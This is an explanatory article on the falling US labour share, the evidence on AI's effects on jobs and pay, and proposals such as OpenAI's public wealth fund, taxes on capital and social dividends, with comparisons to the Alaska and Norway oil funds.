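
The labour share is the percentage of output paid to workers, including employers' contributions to their benefits. If a bakery adds $100 of value to its flour and pays its bakers $60, its labour share is 60%. The other $40 covers interest, taxes on production and wear on the ovens as well as profit, so the owners don't keep all of it.

Workers' share of income in the main US series was most recently 52.8%, in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and was still 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%, so well over half of the fall since 2000 happened before generative AI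 existed as a product.

US output is about $33 trillion a year, and the series covers about three-quarters of it. Without the 11-point fall since 2000, workers would receive roughly $2.8 trillion more a year, assuming output were the same.

Employees' share is even lower in the Commerce Department's data, at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The country is on track for its first year below half since those records began in 1929.

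The two measures differ mainly in how they treat the self-employed and which parts of the economy they include. A plumber with her own business earns a single sum that is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her van and tools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics splits this sum by assuming that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in their sector (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The Commerce measure counts only employees' pay as labour income, so it counts none of the plumber's. It also includes government, where most of the measured income is pay, and housing, where hardly any is.

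A narrower series, FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector*, avoids guessing about the self-employed by leaving out unincorporated businesses. It covers less of the economy, though.

| Measure | Coverage | Self-employed people | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business | About 76% of GDP | Estimated pay included | 52.8%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Employee pay in gross domestic income | Whole economy | Income not counted as pay | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 |
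| Employees of nonfinancial corporations | About 51% of GDP | Left out | Down 0.7% over the year to the third quarter of 2025 |

None of these measures separates rich people from poor people. A chief executive's salary counts as labour income, while the dividends in a nurse's pension fund count as capital income. Workers' total pay can also rise while the labour share falls. If an economy grew from $100 to $200 while the labour share dropped from 60% to 40%, total pay would rise from $60 to $80.

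In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.2%, while hourly pay fell 0.1% after adjusting for consumer prices. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, noted that workers had produced more all year without a proportional gain in real pay.

The details of that quarter don't fit very well with AI as the cause of the record low. The labour share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In the second quarter, unit labour costs rose at an annual rate of 1.3% while the price of output rose at 7.0%, so the share fell because prices rose faster than pay. Productivity grew by only 1.4% and hours worked went up slightly, which means firms did not suddenly produce much more with fewer people.

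The third quarter of 2026 looked more like automation. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% and unit labour costs fell 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Unless businesses cut their prices even faster, the labour share must have fallen again. But quarterly productivity growth is noisy. Its annual rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.6% in the fourth.

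Estimates of the share are also revised as better data come in. The first estimate for early 2026, as reported by Indeed Hiring Lab, was 54.1%, and the Bureau later lowered it to 53.7%. That revision is nearly half as large as the next quarter's fall, so a single quarter's change is weak evidence in an argument about AI, but the 25-year decline is far too large for revisions to explain.

### When automation lowers the labour share

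Cheaper machines can lower or raise the labour share. Firms buy more machines but pay less for each, so their total spending on machines could rise or fall. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. An elasticity of 2 means that when machines become 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 2% more machines per worker.

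Suppose a firm spends $60 on pay and $40 on machines, and then the price of machines halves while wages stay the same. The table shows how much the firm spends on machines for every $60 of pay after it adjusts to the new price.

| Elasticity | Machines per worker | Machine spending per $60 of pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | $28 | 68% |
| 1 | Twice as many | $40 | 60% |
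| 2 | Four times as many | $80 | 43% |

Cheaper machines therefore lower the labour share if the elasticity is above 1 and raise it if the elasticity is below 1. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing, while Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, estimated about 1.25 by comparing countries. Both estimates cover machines that mostly needed people to run them. An AI agent that handles a customer's complaint from start to finish is a closer substitute for a worker than a lathe is, so the elasticity for AI could well be higher.

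Automation can also lower the labour share when the elasticity is modest, by moving whole tasks from people to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) set this out in *Automation and New Tasks*. In a simple version, an economy has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each. If people do 60 of them, the labour share is 60%. If machines take over six of those, the share falls to 54%. If six new tasks that only people can do then replace six obsolete machine tasks, it returns to 60%.

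Acemoglu and Restrepo found that automation displaced American workers faster in the three decades before 2017 than in the previous four decades, and that new tasks offset less of the displacement. This is one explanation for why workers' share of income fell before generative AI. AI would push the share down further if it continued this pattern.

The split between workers and owners may also depend on who owns whatever remains scarce. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, described two possibilities in a speech at Yale in November 2026. In one, competition makes AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as quoted in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), and small businesses get access to skills they couldn't afford before. In the other, a handful of companies dominate and the gains go to their owners. Barr also mentioned workers' bargaining power, according to IANS's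 *US* (2026).

Altman told the BlackRock summit that OpenAI wanted to make AI "too cheap to meter". If competition forced every AI company to sell at close to cost, customers would get most of the benefit and the companies might not make much profit for the public to share. Income could still move from workers to the owners of other scarce things, such as land, energy or the firms that used AI best.

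### What AI has done to jobs and pay so far

Some of the clearest signs of displacement are among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The drop was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it, and it took the form of fewer jobs rather than lower pay.

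The researchers accounted for events that affected a whole firm, so across-the-board cuts at technology companies don't alone explain the result. But firms that hired too many juniors during the pandemic boom might have produced a similar pattern. The finding is good evidence that young workers in these jobs fared badly, but weaker evidence that AI was the only cause.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 1%. The two studies can both be right, because an average across people who already have jobs can hide a fall in hiring. Both also describe earlier and weaker tools. Altman said in March 2026 that AI had become a "major economic utility" only in the previous few months. If he is right,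 the small effects measured in 2024 are a poor guide to 2026.

Barr said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement", but he saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. He also saw AI raising demand and creating jobs elsewhere.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That is a tiny share of US layoffs, which normally exceed a million a month. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend.

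Subtracting one number from the other wouldn't give AI's net effect on employment, because the layoffs are a running total over three and a half years, while the construction figure compares employment with a trend. Many of the people laid off will also have found other work. Building jobs can disappear once the data centres are finished, and they don't suit many of the people laid off, such as graphic designers. The layoff count could be too high, because blaming AI for job cuts can make a company look better, or too low, because a company that stops hiring graduates doesn't announce a layoff.

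Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions took another 78,000 jobs off the figures for the previous two months, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes this to people leaving the workforce, which he says shrank by a million in a year.

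The economist Guy Berger disputes that. The government updates its population estimates every January without correcting the earlier figures, so comparing figures from before and after an update can mislead. Berger calculates in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) that the workforce grew by 337,000 when measured with a consistent series. That is still slow growth, so the country needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Berger's explanation seems better than mass automation, especially as the largest losses Rainey lists were 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, which is not where AI is most advanced. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI.

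Hourly wages had risen 3% over the year, less than the 3.7% inflation rate, so workers' real pay had fallen. Altman's premise doesn't require mass unemployment, since income can shift from workers to owners while nearly all workers still have jobs.

### Will pay hold up?

The case for a much larger shift rests on what happens once AI can do almost any job. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, the economist who developed the task model with Daron Acemoglu, models an economy where no firm will pay a person much more than the same work would cost from a computer. The supply of compute keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, so workers' share of income eventually approaches zero. They could still earn as much as before, but in an economy many times larger.

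*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, is less reassuring about pay. In its model, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. If automation is slow enough, there is always work for people and wages can keep rising. If machines learn to do everything people can do, wages collapse. Wages can fall even before then if automation displaces workers faster than new investment can employ them.

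The best reason to expect pay to hold up is that production has bottlenecks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that when tasks depend on each other, people can keep a large share of income even if machines do most of the tasks. If AI drafts a contract for almost nothing but the client still needs a lawyer to negotiate it, the lawyer's time becomes most of the cost. New kinds of jobs have also kept appearing. David Autor and colleagues (2024) estimated in *New Frontiers* that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940.

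That history is encouraging only if people remain better than machines at the new tasks. People kept that advantage in the past because someone had to design a new machine for each job, which took years. A general AI system might learn the new task as quickly as a person could. But people may still want a human teacher or judge even when a machine is as good, and firms often take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. The argument for a large shift seems stronger the more capable AI becomes, but neither side can say with much confidence when it would happen. In Barr's view, "no one knows the degree to which the benefits will be shared".

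Restrepo's account would gain support if productivity grew fast for several years while hours stayed flat or fell, and if the labour share fell most in the industries using the most AI. A fall in the labour share that came mainly from rising prices, as in the second quarter of 2026, wouldn't support it. It would also matter if the trouble among 22-year-old programmers spread to 40-year-olds and began to lower their pay. If firms instead started hiring juniors again for work that AI had made possible, that would repeat Autor's pattern.

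Profits would help show where the money was going. If the price of AI kept falling and its makers' margins stayed thin, the gains would be reaching customers, as in Barr's more hopeful scenario. If a few AI companies kept earning large margins while pay stagnated, the result would be much closer to the future Altman describes.

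## How does owning a share differ from receiving a fixed payment?

Altman argues that AI will move income from workers to the owners of capital. A share of that capital would grow as this happens but a fixed payment wouldn't, so he thinks people would do better with the share.

The history of the labour share only partly supports the forecast about AI so far. If the forecast comes true, most people will miss out, because the top 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The claims about the payment and the share follow almost directly from arithmetic. The conclusion is weaker, because a government can make a payment grow without giving anyone a share.

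### A worked example

Suppose a country's income is 100 per person, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. The government could pay everyone a fixed 10. Or it could divide a quarter of all the capital equally among everyone, which would also pay each person 10.

Then AI doubles income to 200, and 70% of it goes to capital. The share now pays 35, while the fixed payment is still 10. Workers' pay is still 60, or 30% of 200, so someone living on average pay and the fixed payment has gained nothing from the boom. If AI instead does worse than expected and capital income falls to 20, the share pays only 5.

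| | At first | AI booms | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | 100 | 200 | 80 |
| Of which capital income | 40 | 140 | 20 |
| Fixed payment | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Payment of 10% of all income | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| 25% tax on capital income, shared equally | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| Ownership of 25% of capital | 10 | 35 | 5 |

In the boom, the fixed payment drops from a tenth of average income to a twentieth. Altman is right that a fixed payment falls behind average income as the economy grows, and Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) warn in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that it would quickly become irrelevant.

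The example assumes that people own a quarter of all capital, though, and owning a quarter of only the AI companies could earn them much less. In the model that Growiec and his co-authors use, AI software eventually becomes so abundant that its share of national income falls towards zero, and the income goes to the owners of hardware, such as chips and robots. If that happened, a public that owned shares only in the makers of AI models could miss most of the gains.

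### A tax can pay the same amount

A 25% tax on capital income, divided equally, pays exactly what the share pays in all three cases. In Growiec and colleagues' model, too, after-tax incomes are the same whether people own the capital or receive the proceeds of a tax on it, as long as the payment keeps rising with capital income.

The main objection to Altman's argument is that a flat payment could be indexed, meaning tied by law to something that grows. Knight reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested funding a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. The payment could then rise with the tax revenue.

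A government could also tie payments to workers' losses instead of owners' gains. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a surcharge on the AI profits of large firms to fund rebates for low-wealth workers in the most exposed jobs. The surcharge would apply only when an indicator turned negative, so it would cost nothing if AI benefited workers. But people who had been out of work for years might get nothing.

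Taxes and shares can affect investment differently, even when they pay the public the same amount. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) separates the return investors need from anything they earn above it, which economists call rent. Suppose a firm will build a data centre only if it earns at least 5% a year, and it expects 6%. A 25% tax on the whole return leaves 4.5%, so the firm doesn't build. A 25% tax on only the extra percentage point leaves 5.75%, so it does. Taxing only the rent would be ideal, but rent is hard to identify, because the prospect of a high profit on one project may have persuaded investors to risk money on several others that failed.

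A public fund that buys shares at the market price avoids the problem, because other investors keep their full return. But somebody has to provide the money, and the price already includes the growth that investors expect. If they expect AI companies to grow tenfold, the public will earn an unusually high return only if the companies do even better than that. Owning shares therefore doesn't redistribute much unless the public gets them free.

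Taking shares without paying for them amounts to a one-off tax on the existing owners. In theory, this doesn't harm investment if nobody expects it. But investors who have lost a quarter of their shares may fear losing another quarter, and Korinek and Lockwood think this fear makes such a tax impractical.

Altman's 2021 plan to collect 2.5% of each large company's value every year is closer to an ordinary tax than it looks. On a share that returns 5% a year, it would take half of the return, so investors might respond much as they would to a 50% tax on capital income, whether the tax is collected in shares or cash. Collecting it in shares does seem legally possible. Law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz note in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells in 1929, and they see company stock as a modern equivalent.

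Korinek and Lockwood would rather fund payments by taxing what people spend, at least while humans still do most of the consuming. A steady tax on spending also taxes existing wealth when its owners spend it, and it doesn't reduce the reward for saving. They still see a role for public shareholdings as insurance, because governments rely heavily on taxing wages. In their model, the most a government can raise from wage taxes, as a share of output, is L / (1 + eL), where L is the labour share and e measures how strongly people's work responds to their take-home pay. If e is 0.5, a fall in the labour share from 60% to 30% cuts the maximum from 46% of output to 26%. Shares would probably pay more when the labour share was lower.

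### Social dividends

In 1964, the British economist James Meade raised the same worry that Altman later would. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, he imagined automation leaving a few very rich owners and a mass of people competing to be their servants. In *Agathotopia* (1989), he proposed that the state own about half of the country's business capital and use the return to pay every citizen a social dividend.

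Meade called this "topsy-turvy nationalisation". When Britain nationalised industries after the Second World War, the government took over their management but had to compensate the owners, so it gained little income. Meade wanted the government to have the income and leave the management alone. He preferred owning to taxing because a generous payment funded entirely by taxes would need very high rates. But a state with few assets has to tax, borrow or save for a long time before it can acquire a half share.

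The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs defends cash payments that don't depend on the state owning capital. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he argues for the highest basic income an economy can sustain. He reasons that people owe much of what they earn to things they did nothing to create, such as natural resources, inherited technology and the luck of having a good job, so everyone should have a portion of those earnings. His basic income isn't a fixed sum, because the highest sustainable payment rises as a country gets richer. In *Basic Income* (2017), he and Yannick Vanderborght use a quarter of GDP per head as a benchmark. In the worked example, that would be 25 at first and 50 after the boom. Both payments are larger than what the 25% share of capital provides, but they also cost much more.

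Matt Bruenig, who founded the American think tank People's Policy Project, combined ownership with a universal payment in *Social Wealth Fund for America* (2018). A public fund would gradually acquire shares and other assets, and every adult would hold one share in the fund. They would collect a yearly dividend but couldn't sell their share to cash in future payments. For the recipient, this is very similar to a basic income indexed to returns on capital.

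### Could AI profits fund a basic income?

Whichever approach a government takes, it can pay out only as much of AI's income as it collects. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates how productive AI would have to be for the public's share to fund a basic income of $12,000 a year for each adult, which would total about 11% of US GDP.

Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42% of the tasks in the economy, that no new kinds of work appear, and that operating and compliance costs use up 60% of the income from AI. The public gets 14.5% of the rest, based on the effective federal corporate tax rate. To fund the payment, AI would have to make automation 5.6 times as productive as before AI on the tasks that machines can do. If the public's share were a third, 3.2 times would be enough. A smaller payment, worth 5% of GDP, would require 3.3 times at the current tax rate.

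The 5.6 figure doesn't hold up against the model's own budget equation:

payment as a share of GDP = public's portion × (1 − cost share) × AI capital income as a share of GDP

With a public portion of 14.5% and costs of 60%, the government receives 5.8 cents of each dollar that AI capital earns. To fund a payment worth 11% of GDP, AI capital would have to earn 1.9 times GDP, which is impossible. Even if AI capital earned the country's entire income, the government could fund only about half of the payment. If the public portion were a third, the plan would become possible, but AI capital would still have to earn 83% of GDP.

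The deduction for costs may be too large. Much of that money becomes income for chip makers, power companies and their staff, which a government can also tax. Without the deduction, AI capital would have to earn 76% of GDP at the current tax rate, or 33% if the public got a third.

More capable AI therefore can't make up for a small public claim, and Nayebi's main conclusion is similar. The claim can come from taxes, shares or both. For example, the United Arab Emirates taxes companies at only 9%, but Abu Dhabi also has large state investment funds. Nayebi adds that more competition between AI companies would make a payment harder to fund, because there would be less profit to share. Competition would also lower prices for customers, so this is a poor argument for protecting monopolies.

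### What else an owner gets

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares these policies by how much control they give people. Citizens who receive a basic income can influence companies only through the politicians who tax and regulate them. A state fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps collecting dividends if the company moves abroad. If citizens hold the shares themselves, they can vote without going through the state.

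Shares give people a say in a company only if they carry votes, and someone with one of 250 million equal stakes would have too small a vote to change what the company does. A fund that votes all of those stakes together could, so collective ownership may give people more influence than separate shareholdings, provided they can influence the fund.

Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme version of the case for control, in which citizens own the machines and can switch them off. Workers can strike because employers need them, and some historians and economists think this helped produce democracy and the welfare state. If robots did all the work, people who relied on government cheques couldn't threaten to strike. But rich countries already support many people whose labour employers don't value highly, especially the elderly, and Trammell and Ho accept that this could continue indefinitely.

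Shares may also last longer than a payment that depends on each new government. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. They could achieve this by getting the indexing rule changed, without anyone announcing a cut. Taking people's shares away is harder because courts protect property. Shares that the state holds for everyone are less secure, because a later government can sell the fund or spend its returns on something else. A stake that rests only on a contract may be even less secure. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that the same administration or the next could undo it.

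Not everyone wants the arrangement to be hard to change. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, sees an advantage in tax-funded cash because voters can debate it, revise it and organise for more. People who expect future voters to be generous should prefer tax-funded cash, while those who expect owners of AI to dominate politics have more reason to want shares.

Ownership also gives people a claim on profits that a company hasn't paid out. Many fast-growing companies pay no dividends for years, and governments usually collect no capital gains tax until somebody sells, but a shareholder's wealth still rises in the meantime. That wealth compounds, as Altman hopes, only if people leave the returns invested, which a family that needs its dividend for food can't do. At 7% a year, $1,000 roughly doubles in ten years if the owner reinvests the returns, but it stays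 at $1,000 if the owner spends the $70 every year instead.

Altman also thinks that ownership changes how people behave. In April he used the phrase "collective alignment of shared upside" when describing what society needs, as quoted in AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*. In 2022 he told the GovAI seminar that start-ups get more long-term commitment from staff by paying them in stock than by paying high cash salaries. The comparison isn't very convincing, because an engineer with stock in a start-up can help raise its value, but an unemployed driver with a few AI shares can't. Shares might still make the driver resent AI companies less, which would benefit those companies even if the driver was no better off.

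Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might provide shares instead of cash that people could invest themselves: people may save too little, everyone may benefit when ownership is widely spread, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. The results of Altman's cash study fit the concern about saving. William Gale told the GovAI seminar that people would probably hold on to shares more readily than cash, which could build their wealth over ten or twenty years. This depends on whether they can afford not to sell.

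### Russia's vouchers

Russia tried giving shares to everyone in the 1990s. From October 1992, the government gave each citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in state companies at auction, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. By the middle of 1994, around 15,000 medium and large companies had become mostly privately owned. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who worked on the programme, describe it in *Privatizing Russia* (1995).

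The vouchers made few ordinary people rich. Prices rose about 26-fold during 1992, so 10,000 roubles soon bought very little, and in early 1993 a voucher sold for less than $10. Many people who needed money sold theirs to dealers. Others put them into funds that later failed or disappeared. At auction prices, all of Russian industry was worth only about $12 billion. In most companies, managers and workers used an option to buy 51% of the shares on easy terms, which left the public to bid for the rest.

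Vouchers were only one reason ownership in Russia became so concentrated. Some of the most famous fortunes came from a separate 1995 scheme in which banks lent the government money and ended up with large oil and metals companies. Russia also had weak courts, little protection for small shareholders and almost no reliable information about what its companies were worth. Someone selling a share in a large listed American company today would get a much fairer price.

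Selling shares could cause problems even at a fair price. In the worked example, a share that pays 10 a year might sell for 200. Selling it to clear debts might be sensible, but if AI then boomed, the seller would miss out on the 35 a year their neighbours received. If enough poor people sold, ownership would become concentrated again.

Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that people shouldn't be able to transfer their shares at all. John Roemer, an American economist whose earlier scheme they cite, offered a compromise in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). Every adult would get coupons to invest in companies through mutual funds. They could switch investments and keep the dividends, but they couldn't turn the coupons into cash.

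A ban on selling shares prevents someone with a medical emergency from using the wealth they supposedly own. It also removes much of the difference between shares and payments. If people can't sell their shares and the government casts the votes, they have an indexed payment backed by an investment fund. That may still be more durable than a tax-funded payment, but it is far from what most people mean by ownership.

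### Living on a dividend

A share works as insurance for people with jobs. If AI takes their jobs, the share will probably pay more, and if AI falls short of expectations, they still have their wages. Korinek and Lockwood value public shareholdings for a similar reason, since nobody knows how far or how fast AI will advance. For a household with no other income, the same share is a gamble. The table uses the worked example again, with average pay of 60.

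| | AI booms, person loses job | AI disappoints, person keeps job | AI disappoints, person has no job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment of 10 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| 25% share of capital | 35 | 65 | 5 |
| Half of each | 22.5 | 67.5 | 7.5 |

Losing 5 hardly matters to someone with an income of 70, but it halves an income of 10. If food and rent cost 8, the household with no job can cover them with the fixed payment but not with the share, however much the share might have paid in a boom.

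The insurance can also fail for people with jobs. Between late 2007 and early 2009, American share prices fell by more than half, and unemployment went on to double to 10%. Many people lost their jobs and a large part of their savings in the same recession. Dividends fell much less, by roughly a fifth in 2009. So a household that lives on dividends takes a smaller risk than one that has to sell shares to pay its bills, and a ban on selling would at least prevent people from selling when prices are lowest.

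These risks are the best reason for wanting a cash floor, which pays for necessities in a bad year, as well as a dividend, which lets people gain in a good one. Altman's 2021 plan had something similar. Gale told the GovAI seminar that he liked basic income as a supplement to existing benefits, combined with a wage subsidy for people in work. Supporters of broad ownership don't always reject cash. Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* calls for spreading wealth "instead of relying solely on" redistributing income, which leaves room for both.

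Splitting the money between a fixed payment and a share makes each one smaller. In the example, half of each still leaves the jobless household below the 8 it needs when AI disappoints. To guarantee 8, the government would have to find another 0.5 per person just when capital income had halved. Land or consumer spending would be a better source for that money than AI profits, because the guarantee is most useful when those profits have collapsed.

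## How would a public wealth fund work, and how much would it pay?

The amount a public wealth fund could pay each citizen would depend mostly on how much it owned. If it held 5% of OpenAI at the valuation the company was seeking in early December 2026, it could pay each American about $7 a year.

### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI proposed the fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper published on 6 April 2026, three weeks before The Atlantic released Altman's interview. The company called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In the passage that Gardels quotes, the fund would give every citizen, including those who own no shares today, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". It could invest in both AI companies and other firms that use AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". This wording would also allow the fund to spend its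 returns on public services instead of paying citizens directly.

OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the fund's first assets would come from. It didn't offer any of its own shares, and it didn't name a size, a payout rate or a body to run the fund. The 5% stake that newspapers wrote about in July came from reports of private talks with President Trump and doesn't appear in OpenAI's paper. To fill in the missing details, Gardels uses the 2.5% yearly share tax from Altman's 2021 essay, but OpenAI didn't include that tax in its 2026 paper.

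In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI does suggest other taxes, to replace the payroll taxes that the government would lose if income moved from workers to owners. It proposes raising more from corporate income and rich people's capital gains, and exploring taxes on automated labour. It would pair these with incentives for firms to keep and retrain their staff. It also proposes unemployment and wage insurance that would expand automatically when labour-market data worsened. OpenAI gives no tax rates and doesn't say whether any of the revenue would go into the fund.

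Two days later, Eryk Salvaggio called the paper "a policymercial, marketing copy dressed as policy proposals" in Tech Policy Press. Salvaggio cited, among other examples, a section on helping workers start companies with AI, in which OpenAI gave state and federal government no role. The fund is a more serious proposal because only a government could set one up, but OpenAI left most of its design unspecified.

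OpenAI has since paid other organisations to work on some of the details. In August it awarded grants to 14 projects after more than 400 people and organisations responded to its call, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The projects share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. The European Centre for International Political Economy will compare ways of spreading ownership, including social wealth funds, pension funds and employee ownership. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, will study how AI could change what governments collect from wages, profits and capital gains.

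Several other grants fund related work. The Centre for European Policy Studies will study who gets the gains from AI in Europe, and the Windfall Trust will run working groups on tax and welfare in several countries. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will build AI agents that simulate how households respond to government payments. The projects last six months, and results are due in 2027. None of the published summaries includes plans for a costed design for an American public wealth fund.

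### How Alaska pays its dividend

Altman took inspiration from the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to The Algorithm. Alaska owns the land under its largest oil fields, so oil companies pay the state royalties on what they pump out. A constitutional amendment that voters approved in 1976 requires at least a quarter of those royalties to go into the fund. A state-owned corporation invests the money around the world in shares, bonds, property and private companies. Politicians can't spend the saved royalties without changing the constitution, but they can spend what the investments earn.

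A 2018 law limits the yearly withdrawal from Alaska's fund to 5% of its average value over five earlier years. Averaging keeps the withdrawal steady. If the fund lost 20% of its value and didn't recover, the first bad year would lower the average by only 4%. The money goes into the state budget, and the legislature decides how much to pay residents as a dividend and how much to spend on schools, roads and everything else. Anyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intends to stay can claim the dividend, and parents can claim it for their children.

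Fortune (2025) reported that the fund held $83 billion in September 2025. The 2026 dividend was $1,200, including a $200 energy relief payment, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Mark Sabbatini of the Juneau Independent explains that the state could afford the extra $200 because the Iran war had pushed up oil prices. More than 600,000 people were due to receive the money. Payments of this size are useful but far too small to serve as an income. Fortune describes a mother who expected her family's three cheques in 2025 to cover a $2,600 bill and leave a little for her two sons.

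The fund could pay far more than it does. A 5% withdrawal from $83 billion is about $4.2 billion, or nearly $7,000 for each recipient, so a $1,000 dividend is only about a seventh of that. Most of the rest helps pay for the state government, which collects no income tax.

Alaska used to set the dividend with a formula that paid out about half of the fund's average yearly income. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's payments. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the formula didn't bind the legislature. Since then, lawmakers have set the amount in budget negotiations, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). In 2025 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,900 per person and lawmakers approved $1,000. Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 dividend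 was the smallest in the state's history, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

So the constitution has protected the savings but not the dividend. A federal fund would face the same pressure, since Congress already spends far more than it collects in taxes. To give people a share they can count on, the law would have to protect the payout rule as strongly as it protected the assets.

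Alaska also provides some of the best evidence on how a payment to everyone affects work. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that together had closely resembled it before the first dividend in 1982. The paper found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%.

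The researchers' explanation is that some Alaskans worked less, but residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. Altman's trial was too small to measure this effect. But the Alaskan dividend is far smaller than the trial's payments, and the state funds it from oil without taxing wages. A large payment funded by taxes could easily reduce work.

### Norway's fund pays no dividend

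Norway's fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or roughly $360,000 for every Norwegian, but it makes no direct payments to citizens. The government puts its income from oil and gas into the fund. Managers at the central bank invest the money entirely abroad, partly so that it doesn't push up prices and wages at home. The fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares.

Norway's government aims to withdraw an average of about 3% of the fund a year, the return it expects after inflation. It can take more in a recession and less in a boom. The money pays for around a quarter of the budget, covering the gap between state spending and revenue from outside the oil industry. Norwegians therefore get their share through hospitals, pensions and lower taxes. This probably benefits people who are often ill more than equal dividends would, and healthy young workers less.

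If Norway paid out the 3% in cash instead, each person would receive about $10,700 a year, close to the $12,000 in Altman's trial. A public fund can therefore grow large enough to support something like a basic income. But Norway has only 5.6 million people, and it has spent three decades saving the proceeds of an enormous oil industry. It also takes far more than 5% of that industry's profits. Oil companies pay 78% tax, and the state owns large stakes in the oil fields and in the biggest producer, Equinor.

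Norway and Alaska also had an easier claim to the money, because the oil was public property before any company pumped it. OpenAI's shares already belong to its investors, its staff and the nonprofit foundation that oversees it.

### What 5% of OpenAI would pay

The yearly payment from a stake in a company follows from four numbers:

payment per person = stake × company value × payout rate ÷ population

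The payout rate is the share of its value that the fund pays out each year. A rate of 4% lies between Norway's 3% and Alaska's 5%. If the fund's investments returned 7% a year after inflation, it could pay out 4% and still grow by 3%.

In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). At that valuation, 5% of the company was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million Americans. A fund that held this stake and paid out 4% of its value each year would give each person $5 a year.

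The Algorithm's *Your family’s $300 stake in OpenAI* (2026) divides the same $42.6 billion among 133 million households. Its headline figure is the value of each household's shares, about $320. A household could receive that sum only once, by selling its whole stake. A yearly payment would be about $13 per household.

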